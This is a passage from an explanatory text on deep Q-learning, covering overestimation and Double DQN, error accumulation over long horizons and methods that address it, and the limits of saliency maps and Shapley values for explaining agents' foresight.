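The overestimation grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if $m$ actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the maximum estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

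The bias can change which action the agent chooses. If going on from A led to a room with ten actions, each worth 5, going on would be worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, less than the 5 for taking. With errors of this kind in the room, the average target for going on would be $0.9 \times 5.82 \approx 5.24$, so the agent would tend to go on. The bias would be harmless if it were the same size in every Q-value, but in practice it differs between states.

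This bias occurs even when rewards aren't random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found it when they fitted curves to exact values at a few points, because the curves were wrong between the points. Any source of error is enough to cause it, including a network that hasn't finished learning.

### Double DQN

The maximum uses the same estimates to pick the best action and to supply that action's value. An action with a positive error is more likely to be picked, and its value then includes that error. *Double Q-learning* picks the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another. In the two-action example, if the two sets have independent errors, the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0, so the bias disappears.

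DQN already has two networks, so the change is small. *Double DQN* picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the agents' average Q-values with the discounted returns their final policies earned. DQN's values were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the scores fell as the estimates rose sharply during training. Double DQN's values were much closer to the actual returns, and its training was far steadier.

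This finding also casts doubt on using average Q-values to track progress. Mnih and colleagues suggested them in 2013 as a more stable measure than scores because they rose more smoothly during training. In Asterix, however, the average Q-value rose while play got worse.

With the same settings, Double DQN raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level, and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%. In a harder test, each game began from positions that a human expert had reached, so the agent couldn't rely on a memorised sequence of moves, and the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. The gains were uneven, with Road Runner rising from 233% to 617% and Centipede falling from 63% to 21%. Pong had little room to improve because DQN already played it optimally, even though its value estimates were slightly too high.

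Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver suggested that overestimation, rather than the deadly triad, caused the instability they saw. In the 2018 experiment, overestimation seemed to be only part of the cause. A variant that corrected for overestimation but took its values from the network being trained showed soft divergence in 33% of runs. That was about half the rate of plain Q-learning, but well above the rate of a variant that also used a target network.

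Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation because its target network is an old copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. Right after each copy they are identical, and Double DQN is then the same as Q-learning. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trained two sets of Q-values on different samples, and each set evaluates the actions the other picks. The two sets share most of their network but have separate output layers. This method reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games, but took about 11% longer to run.

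### Learning without a target network or replay buffer

For about a decade, most forms of deep Q-learning kept both the replay buffer and the target network, although a large buffer takes up memory and a frozen target delays the spread of new information. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can learn without either, using a method called *PQN* (parallelised Q-network).

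PQN relies mainly on *LayerNorm* instead of a target network. LayerNorm is a standard operation that rescales the signals within a layer to a common size. The example with $w$ and $2w$ suggests why this helps. The estimates in that example grew because the number multiplying $w$ was twice as large in the second state as in the first. If both numbers were 1, the update would be proportional to $(\gamma - 1)w$, which always moves $w$ towards 0. LayerNorm limits such differences in size whatever policy produced the data. Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning converges with LayerNorm and a penalty on large parameters if the normalised layer is wide enough.

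They also tested this on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make off-policy TD learning diverge. The combination kept learning stable, and LayerNorm accounted for most of the effect. The theorem guarantees that the parameters settle at a point where the average update is zero, but Gallici and colleagues note that the Q-values there can still differ from the true ones.

PQN replaces the replay buffer with many copies of the game played at once. The copies are in different situations at any moment, so a batch of their latest steps is both varied and recent. PQN also mixes targets of different lengths, using a parameter $\lambda$ like the one in TD(λ). On ten Atari games, a $\lambda$ of 0.65 worked much better than one-step targets. Adding back a buffer of a million steps gave the same final performance but made training about six times slower.

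PQN matched Rainbow's median score on the 57 Atari games after an extra 100 million frames. It still trained about 50 times faster in real time, because Rainbow takes around three days per game. PQN reached human level on 40 of the 57 games and did worst on those where rewards are hard to find by random exploration. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN by redesigning the layers that process the images.

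The speed depends on a simulator that can run many copies of the task in parallel. A single robot can't collect experience that way. PQN can learn from one copy, but it learns better with more. An agent that gathers data slowly has more reason to store old steps and reuse them.

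## How far ahead can learned values see accurately?

A neural network trained like DQN rarely fits its targets exactly, and because it bootstraps, an error near the end of a task can affect the values of all earlier states. A Q-value's accuracy therefore depends on how many small errors lie between the action and its rewards, and whether they cancel or add up.

### How errors add up along a chain

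Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, work this out exactly for a chain of states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_H$. A fixed policy moves along the chain, nothing is random, there is no discounting, and the value at the end is already correct. Let $Q_t$ be the estimate at step $t$ and $Q^\pi_t$ the true value. There are two errors to keep apart:

- The *value error*, $\epsilon_t = Q_t - Q^\pi_t$, is the gap between the estimate and the true value.
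- The *Bellman residual*, $e_t = Q_t - (r_t + Q_{t+1})$, is the gap between the estimate and its own target. In this setting it is the TD error with the sign reversed.

The true values satisfy $Q^\pi_t = r_t + Q^\pi_{t+1}$. Substituting $Q_t = Q^\pi_t + \epsilon_t$ into the residual makes the reward and the true values cancel, which leaves

$$e_t = \epsilon_t - \epsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \epsilon_t = e_t + \epsilon_{t+1}$$

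The same step applies to $\epsilon_{t+1}$, then to $\epsilon_{t+2}$, and so on to the end of the chain, where the value error is 0. Therefore

$$\epsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \cdots + e_{H-1}$$

For any set of estimates, the value error at a state is exactly the sum of the residuals from that state to the end of the episode. With discounting, the residual $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

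Suppose the estimates for going on in the corridor are all slightly too low:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Estimate | 5.39 | 7.1 | 9 |
| Target | 6.39 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Bellman residual | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Value error | −2.71 | −1.9 | −1 |

Each estimate is only 1 below its target, but the estimate at A is 2.71 below the true value. The identity gives the same number, $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -2.71$.

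### The square-root law

Residuals with different signs partly cancel. To estimate how much, Xu and colleagues treat them as random across training runs. They assume that each residual averages zero, that all residuals have the same variance whatever the length of the chain, and that residuals far apart are almost uncorrelated. The variance of their sum then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and its typical size grows with the square root. The training loss is the average squared residual, so

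$$\text{typical value error at the start} \approx \sqrt{H \times \text{loss}}$$

up to a constant that depends on how neighbouring residuals are correlated. With a loss of 0.01, a typical residual is 0.1. The typical value error is then 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 10,000 steps.

The error can grow faster than the law predicts. If all the residuals had the same sign, it would reach 1,000 over 10,000 steps. Xu and colleagues describe how this could happen when every reward is negative and the network's estimates shrink towards zero, which makes every residual positive. The error can also grow more slowly than the law predicts if residuals tend to alternate in sign. With a table trained to convergence, all the residuals are zero, so no error accumulates. In practice, the limits of the network, unfinished training and the lag of the target network keep the residuals from disappearing.

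Discounting limits how far the value error can grow. With gamma at 0.995, the typical error levels off at about 10 times the typical residual if the residuals are independent, or 200 times if they have the same sign, however long the chain is. Song, Park and Lee (2026) prove a matching bound for repeated Bellman updates with random noise in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*. The expected squared error is eventually at most $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the squared noise in each update. But the same gamma reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to less than 1% of its value.

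### Why a small loss does not guarantee accurate values

Suppose every estimate is 100 too high and gamma is 0.99. Each target is then too high by $0.99 \times 100 = 99$, so the residual is only 1. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) compare this with estimates that are too high or too low by 1 at random. Those residuals also average 1 in size, although the estimates are a hundred times more accurate.

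If the task has an end, the mistake shows up at the last step, where the target is the reward alone and the residual is the full 100. In a long task, though, the last step is only one of many.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general version of the identity that also covers random environments. An action's value error is the sum of the Bellman residuals of all future state-action pairs, each weighted by the pair's discounted occupancy, just as a Q-value is the sum of rewards weighted by those occupancies.

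If the largest residual has size 1 and gamma is 0.99, the largest value error is between about 0.5 and 100. Fujimoto and colleagues also show that, for any MDP, one can construct two sets of value estimates where the set with smaller residuals everywhere has larger value errors everywhere.

The problem is worse when data is missing. Suppose an agent's records include going on from A and from B, but nothing that happened at C. Estimates of 81 at A, 90 at B and 100 at C then have zero residual on every recorded step, but so do estimates of 0 at all three. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises whenever the data lack a state-action pair that the policy would reach from a recorded one.

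They tested the problem on five simulated robots, estimating the values of a fixed expert policy. One method, *Bellman residual minimization*, adjusts the current and the next estimate together to close the gap between them. The other, *fitted Q-evaluation*, holds the next estimate fixed while it adjusts the current one, as DQN does with its target network. The data came from the expert policy or from noisier versions of it. These are the results for a humanoid robot, with value error as a share of the average true value:

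| Data | Residual minimization: squared residual | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

At the highest noise level, fitted Q-evaluation's squared residual was thousands of times larger than the other method's, but its value error was about one-sixth as large. Its value error was lower on every noisy data set for all five robots.

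The residual still has some use. On data from the policy under evaluation, Fujimoto and colleagues found that residuals correlated strongly with value errors among networks trained by the same method. But the residual works poorly for comparing different methods or training on another policy's data. Fitted Q-evaluation improves the estimates only if its targets are accurate enough. They may not be when the data don't include the policy's next action, because the network has to generalise to that action while it is still training.

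### A thousand times more data

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data and larger networks would reduce these errors in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't collect more. They used four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a collection of simulated robot problems: rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles, and guiding a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The largest data sets had a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual size. To isolate the decision problem, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images.

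None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. IQL and SAC+BC use TD learning, CRL learns values without it, and flow BC imitates the recorded actions. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Using a network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved some results, but not enough to master the tasks.

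CRL did much better than the other three in the humanoid maze, which fits the idea that bootstrapping was part of the problem. For a more direct test, Park and colleagues built a *combination lock*, a chain of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. The team trained DQN with one-step and with 64-step targets on data that covered every state and action.

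The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one with one-step targets had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks gave little or no improvement.

Shortening the chain with $n$-step targets also helped SAC+BC do substantially better on many of the robot tasks, with the same network and data. The cubes required a different change. Even imitation went from complete failure to some success on them when one policy chose an intermediate goal and another chose the actions to reach it. This *hierarchical* approach helps because it shortens the distance each policy has to plan for, and a long distance can be a problem even when the values are perfect. Park and colleagues combined both changes in SHARSA. This method and a variant, double SHARSA, were the only ones to make real progress on all four tasks, but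 they did not master them all.

Shorter horizons can also hide the information an agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a method learns only from segments of a fixed length, good and bad policies can look identical even with unlimited data. In the corridor, a two-step segment from A ends before the reward of 10. Unless the method adds an estimate of later rewards, continuing from B and quitting there both appear to be worth 0.

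### Is distance the main obstacle?

In a 2025 blog post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park argues more broadly that current Q-learning doesn't scale well beyond roughly 100 meaningful decisions, because the errors in its targets accumulate. Park uses "scaling" to mean solving longer and harder problems with more data and computation, not solving more problems of the same difficulty. Park also points out that famous successes such as AlphaGo and the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five did not rely on one-step TD learning. Park is still optimistic about Q-learning and presents the post as a call for better algorithms.

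In an online discussion of *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), the commenter lalaland1125 objected that the post misses a larger problem. The number of possible states usually grows exponentially with the horizon, so Q-learning needs exponentially more data to cover them. On-policy methods need less coverage because they collect data only from states that the current policy visits.

The combination lock shows that accumulation can be serious without this problem. Its number of states grows only in proportion to its length, and the data covered all of them. The evidence is less clear for the robot tasks. Park and colleagues checked coverage indirectly, by showing that data from the same scripted behaviour were good enough for versions with fewer objects, but eight cubes can be arranged in far more ways than two. The gains from $n$-step targets suggest that the data contained useful information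 that one-step learning missed, but they don't establish which obstacle is larger.

The two problems can also reinforce each other. If the data don't cover a state, nothing corrects errors in its estimated value, and bootstrapping passes them back to earlier states. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a later response to Park's post, likewise describes errors compounding along the chain of targets.

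### The cost of longer targets

An $n$-step target reduces the number of times errors pass from one estimate to another, but it includes rewards from actions that the agent may no longer choose. Suppose that in a recorded run the agent goes on at A and then quits at B. The one-step target for going on at A uses the highest estimate at B, so it is 8.1 if the estimates are correct. The two-step target is 0 because it uses the recorded decision to quit at B.

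Xu and colleagues combine the two sources of error in an approximate formula:

$$(\text{typical value error at the start})^2 \approx \frac{H}{n} \times \text{loss} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average *advantage* of the recorded actions, meaning the value of each action minus the value of following the target policy in the same state. It is negative when the recorded actions are worse than the target policy's. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, while the second increases because the losses from bad actions all have the same sign and don't cancel.

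In a task of 1,000 steps with a loss of 1 at every target length, one-step targets give a typical error of about 32. Ten-step targets reduce the error to about 13 if each recorded action lowers the return by 0.01 on average, but increase it to about 46 if each lowers the return by 0.05. The best length therefore depends on the data and can vary from step to step within a run.

One remedy is *importance sampling*, which reweights recorded actions by how likely the new policy is to take them. Li, Park and Levine (2025) point out in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* that the weights often have high variance. Limiting them to keep learning stable brings back some of the bias.

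### Extending a target only through good actions

Xu and colleagues' method, *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (HQL), decides separately at each recorded action whether to continue the target. It compares the action with $N$ alternatives from a model trained to imitate the data. If the *critic* (the network that estimates Q-values) rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise, the target uses an estimate at that point. The method works backwards through a recorded run:

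$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, c_{t+1}\big[\,Y_{t+1} - Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\big]$$

The first two terms form the one-step target. The *gate* $c_{t+1}$ is 1 if the next recorded action passes the comparison and 0 otherwise. The bracket contains what the rest of the run adds to the current estimate.

Suppose the critic estimates the value of continuing as 4 at B and 8 at C, and the value of quitting as 0. If the recorded run continues to the end, the target is 10 at C, $7.2 + 0.9 \times (10-8) = 9$ at B, and $3.6 + 0.9 \times (9-4) = 8.1$ at A, so the full discounted reward reaches A in one update. If the run quits at B, the gate closes and removes the correction, so the target at A stays at 3.6. An ordinary two-step target would be 0.

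Xu and colleagues first tested HQL on combination locks of 512 to 4,096 states, sometimes replacing recorded actions with wrong ones. With clean data, the error of one-step learning rose about a thousandfold from the shortest lock to the longest. Learning from 64-step targets avoided this growth but failed when the data contained wrong actions. With wrong actions in the data, HQL had a lower error than both methods at every length.

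The thousandfold increase is much more than the square-root law predicts. The longest lock is only eight times the length of the shortest, so at a fixed loss the error should grow by a factor of about 2.8. Even if all the residuals had the same sign, the error would grow only by a factor of 8. Xu and colleagues don't explain this figure directly, but they note that the law can fail when residuals share a sign, and that unfinished training and target-network lag leave residuals.

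The longest lock may have had too little time to settle, which would also make its loss larger. In the reported experimental settings, the target network moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update, so it lags by about 200 updates. If the lock used the same rate, passing information back through 4,096 states would take about 800,000 updates out of a total of 1 million, compared with about 100,000 for 512 states.

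On six groups of OGBench tasks, HQL reached an average success rate of 0.74, while the best ordinary TD method, which used eight-step targets, reached 0.49. HQL without the gate did worst. With the gate, 77% of HQL's targets were one step long, 17% were two steps long, and none exceeded six. Short targets are expected because a recorded action that was neither better nor worse than the four alternatives used here would pass the gate about one time in five. Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from choosing which targets to extend.

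The gate depends on the critic's ranking of actions, so if the critic wrongly ranks quitting highest at B, a run that quits there passes the gate. HQL also reached only 28% on the giant humanoid maze, so it still has difficulty with long tasks.

### Valuing several actions at once

*Action chunking* gives a Q-value to a short sequence of actions. From A in the corridor, the sequence "go on, go on" is worth 8.1 and "go on, quit" is worth 0. A record of the second no longer lowers the value of the first. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) proves that such a target is unbiased if the agent commits to the whole sequence in advance and the estimate at the end is unbiased.

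But recorded agents often react to what they see. Suppose going on leads at random to one of two rooms, with the prize behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. An agent that looks before choosing always wins, so every record of "go on, left" ends with the prize. An agent that commits to "left" before entering wins only half the time, so the records overstate the value of committing. Li and colleagues prove limits on this error that depend on how closely the recorded outcomes match those of replaying the same actions without looking.

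Longer sequences also give the agent more combinations to search and fewer chances to react. Li and colleagues therefore use long sequences to learn values but have the policy choose shorter ones. Song and colleagues keep an ordinary one-step critic and pull its estimates towards those of a critic for sequences. With gamma at 0.99 and sequences of ten actions, the factor for accumulated error falls from 100 to about 10. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, plain chunking scored 0% on both humanoid mazes. Adding their gate raised chunking's average over all six groups from 45% to 81%.

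### Using recorded returns as limits

Long-horizon Q-learning (LQL), which Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) introduced in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, uses long runs to check the estimates. The best policy can't do worse on average than following a recorded sequence of actions and then acting optimally:

$$Q^*(s_i,a_i) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{j-i-1} r_{j-1} + \gamma^{j-i} \max_a Q^*(s_j,a)\Big]$$

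LQL keeps the one-step loss and adds a penalty when the estimates violate such inequalities. If a run from A collected the 10 and the estimate at A is only 4, the penalty pushes it up towards 8.1. A run that quit at B has a return of 0, which doesn't violate the inequality, so it adds no penalty. A related penalty pushes later estimates down. If the best estimate at A is 8.1, an estimate of 100 at C must be too high, because it would imply 81 at A.

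On the giant humanoid maze, LQL succeeded 75.7% of the time with 64-step runs. One-step learning never succeeded, and $n$-step learning succeeded 38.4% of the time with four steps, its best result, and 6.1% with 64. Rewards in this task are never positive, so the true values can't be positive either. But one-step learning produced positive average estimates in 14 of 15 runs, some above 900, while LQL's estimates stayed within the possible range. LQL's settings differed from those behind HQL's 28%, so we can't tell from these two results which method is better.

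The inequality holds only on average, but LQL applies it to individual runs. If C gave 20 or 0 with equal probability, a lucky run would push the estimate at A towards 16.2, and this penalty would not push it back down after an unlucky run. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this bias, though LQL matched or beat one-step learning at every level of random noise they tried.

### Dividing the distance in half

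Using $n$-step targets shortens the chain only by a constant factor, as Park (2025) notes in *RL without TD learning*. Doubling the length of the task still doubles the number of updates that a reward has to pass through. *Divide-and-conquer* learning avoids this by joining two shorter journeys into a longer one. For an agent whose only aim is to reach a goal $g$, and in an environment without randomness, the best value is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps needed. For any intermediate state $w$,

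$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\, V^*(w,g)$$

with equality when $w$ is on a shortest route. In the corridor, reaching B from A has a value of 0.9, and so does reaching C from B. Their product, 0.81, is the value of reaching C from A. With well-chosen midpoints, ten rounds of doubling cover 1,024 steps, which would take about 1,024 rounds of one-step updates.

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, made this work on large robot tasks by choosing midpoints only from the same recorded run. Using data sets of a billion steps, they compared its success rate with those of one-step TD and Monte Carlo learning:

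| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| Smaller button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Larger button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Full returns did just as well in the maze, so the advantage depends on the task. The method also applies only to reaching goals and assumes that nothing is random.

Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) show in *GTRL* that divide-and-conquer learning can overestimate values when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent at random either to a place one step from the goal or to the start of a ten-step corridor. With gamma at 0.99, the true value is 0.938, but divide-and-conquer learning gives 0.980, as if the agent could always choose the lucky outcome. More data doesn't fix this. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the error by adding a target from one-step TD learning,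 the method that divide-and-conquer learning was meant to replace. This target averages over both outcomes, and it is available even when no recorded run connects a state with the goal. Their method had the highest average success rate on 19 tasks.

### Where language models use bootstrapped values

Most language-model training avoids long chains of bootstrapped targets. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The target is the actual next token in the text, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of any later value.

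For the reinforcement learning that follows, Park's *Q-learning is not yet scalable* reported in 2025 that variants of two on-policy methods, PPO and GRPO, dominated. In its standard form, GRPO generates several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It needs no learned value function, so it doesn't bootstrap. PPO usually trains a value network and combines its TD errors into an estimate of each token's advantage:

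$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

As in TD(λ), setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the bootstrapping. With $\lambda$ below 1, PPO bootstraps but spreads the calculation over many steps. It also evaluates the policy that produced the answers, without taking a maximum over possible next tokens. Park notes that this approach handles long horizons more easily than strict one-step updates, but has higher variance.

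Both methods need fresh data from the current policy. A language model can generate new answers easily, but Park estimates that a real robot would need more than several months to collect as many samples as this stage of training uses. Off-policy learning can reuse old data, so it remains attractive for robots.

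## Why does an explanation of one decision show the future only implicitly?

If the agent in the corridor goes on at A and someone asks why, a correct answer is that "go on" had a Q-value of 8.1 and "take" had one of 5. This is a *local explanation*, an explanation of one decision in one state. A *global explanation* describes the whole policy, for example that the agent goes on wherever it can.

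The local answer, "it had the highest value", leaves out B, C and the reward of 10, and would be just as true if "go on" gave a reward of 8.1 immediately. Yau and colleagues make a similar complaint about explanations of reinforcement learning agents. These explanations usually identify what in the present situation drives an action, but not what the agent expects the action to achieve. People mostly want the second kind of explanation from each other. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions.

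### Methods borrowed from classifiers

Most local methods estimate how much each feature of the present state contributed to the Q-value. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that many of these methods extend earlier ones for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The state takes the place of the input, such as a photograph, and the action takes the place of the label. Saulières (2026), who reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, likewise notes that the widely used methods LIME and SHAP originally explained classifiers.

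Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out that a classifier treats each input as a standalone case. An agent's states, however, are linked, because it reaches each state only through the action it took in the previous one. A method designed to explain how a classifier labels photographs has no way to represent that link.

### Saliency maps

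A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over an image to mark the areas that most affect a network's output. The *gradient* method calculates $\partial Q(s,a)/\partial x_i$ for each pixel $x_i$, which is how fast the Q-value changes as that pixel gets brighter. This method holds the network's parameters fixed and varies the image, which is the reverse of how DQN's training uses a gradient.

Gradient maps can be hard to read, partly because the pixel changes they describe may produce images that never occur in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead blurred one small area at a time and measured how much the output changed. This is a *perturbation* method. For a Q-value, their measure becomes

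$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s_{ij},a)\big)^2$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the state with the area around pixel $(i,j)$ blurred. If blurring the ball lowers a Q-value from 8.1 to 6.1, the ball's saliency is 2. It would also be 2 if the Q-value rose to 10.1, because squaring removes the sign. Greydanus and colleagues used agents with separate outputs for the policy and the state value, and made a map for each.

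Saliency maps of Q-values are also ambiguous because each output of a Q-network reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps For Explaining Atari Agents* notes. Suppose a sign at A shows an immediate bonus of 10 for either action. The Q-values become 15 and 18.1, and the sign is salient for both, even though it has no effect on the choice.

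Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a Q-network that separates the two parts:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of actions. In the original corridor, $V$ at A is 6.55, the average of the two Q-values. The bracket is −1.55 for "take" and +1.55 for "go on". The bonus raises $V$ to 16.55 but leaves the brackets unchanged, so a map of the advantage part wouldn't highlight the sign.

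### Shapley values

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's result fairly among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with two members.

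To explain a Q-value, the features of the state take the place of the parties. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $f(C)$ be the expected Q-value when only the features in the set $C$ are known. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected Q-value when feature $i$ becomes known. The formula averages this change over every order in which the features could become known.

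Suppose C pays 10 only if the agent has a ticket and a lamp at A is lit, and otherwise pays 0. Each condition holds in half of all runs, independently of the other. In one run, both hold. The expected Q-value of going on from A is then:

| Known features | Expected Q-value |
|---|---|
| neither | 2.025 |
| ticket only | 4.05 |
| lamp only | 4.05 |
| both | 8.1 |

The ticket adds 2.025 if it becomes known first and 4.05 if it becomes known after the lamp. Its Shapley value is the average, about 3.04, and the lamp's is the same. Together, the two values account for the whole rise from 2.025 to 8.1.

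This adding up is one of four conditions that define a fair division here. Features with identical effects must get equal contributions, and a feature that never makes a difference must get zero. If a quantity is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's contribution to it must be the same weighted sum of its contributions to those two. Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula meets all four conditions.

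### Where the future drops out

Saliency maps and Shapley values measure how the trained Q-value depends on present features. The Q-value sums the rewards expected later, so a later reward can change the explanation by changing the Q-value. But the explanation only gives a number for each present feature (or pixel) and doesn't include any later state, reward or time.

Suppose we change the ticket example so that "go on" at A immediately gives a reward of 8.1 and ends the run if the agent has a ticket and the lamp is lit, and otherwise gives 0. Every entry in the table stays the same, so the Shapley values are still 3.04 and 3.04. Similarly, if two networks give the same Q-values for every possible image, their gradient and blur maps are identical, even if one network's game gives the reward at once and the other's gives it after a hundred steps. Any method that uses only the Q-values of present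 states and how often those states occur will also give the same explanation if these are the same, regardless of when the rewards arrive.

Comparing the two actions doesn't recover the missing times. The difference between going on and taking is 3.1, and dividing it among the present features again gives numbers without times. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to the value being a single number. Yau and colleagues prove a related result, that expected futures can't in general be recovered from Q-values.

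A local explanation can still refer to the future if one of the features does. A delivery robot might have "distance to the destination" as an input, and the Shapley value for that feature would look like a statement about the journey ahead. But the reference to the future comes from the designer, who put that feature into the state, since the method would treat "battery temperature" in the same way.

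### What local explanations get right about the long term

In the corridor with the ticket, going on from A gives no immediate reward. If gamma were 0, the Q-value of going on would be 0 with or without a ticket, so the ticket would contribute 0. Its contribution of 3.04 therefore comes entirely from later rewards. Someone who knows the immediate reward can infer from the explanation that the ticket matters later, but not where, when or how often.

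Wang and colleagues found such a trace in Enduro, a racing game. The state-value part of their network was sensitive to the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage part was barely sensitive to the image when the road ahead was clear, but became so when a car was immediately in front. Maps of the two parts' sensitivity therefore distinguish what matters for the rest of the run from what matters for the next move.

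In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues found that the value output could become sensitive to the far left of the brick wall within 20 frames and remain so for the next 70, while the agent dug a tunnel there. The map highlighted the tunnel's location before the agent had received most of the reward from it.

They also tested their method on a case with a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed an expert agent's most likely action, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. They then showed 31 students videos of both kinds playing Breakout. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1%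 with them.

This is good evidence that the maps can show which inputs an agent uses. But the agents learned by imitation and didn't need to estimate any later reward, so the result provides no evidence about foresight.

### Testing claims based on saliency maps

People who look at a saliency map often infer future events that it doesn't show. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues saw that as the ball approached, their agent's output depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that would win the point against this particular opponent. They may be right, but they had to infer the series because the map covers only one moment.

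*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers check such conclusions. It found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. In all 46, researchers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own in versions of Atari games that researchers can edit. Moving an object in the game creates a genuine new situation, whereas blurring pixels can create an image that the game would never produce. Their agents, like those of Greydanus and colleagues, output a policy and a value instead of Q-values.

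On a saliency map of Breakout, the area around a tunnel in the wall was bright, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. They also moved the ball and paddle to the left, in case the positions of the ball and paddle explained the difference, but the original pattern didn't reappear, so the saliency depended on location as well as on the tunnel.

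In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient on the saliency map as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned less, to differing degrees, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it gave almost no indication of how much changing it would reduce the agent's earnings.

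In Amidar, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between the enemies' distance and their saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. Enemies had seemed to become brighter in the saliency maps as they approached, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them.

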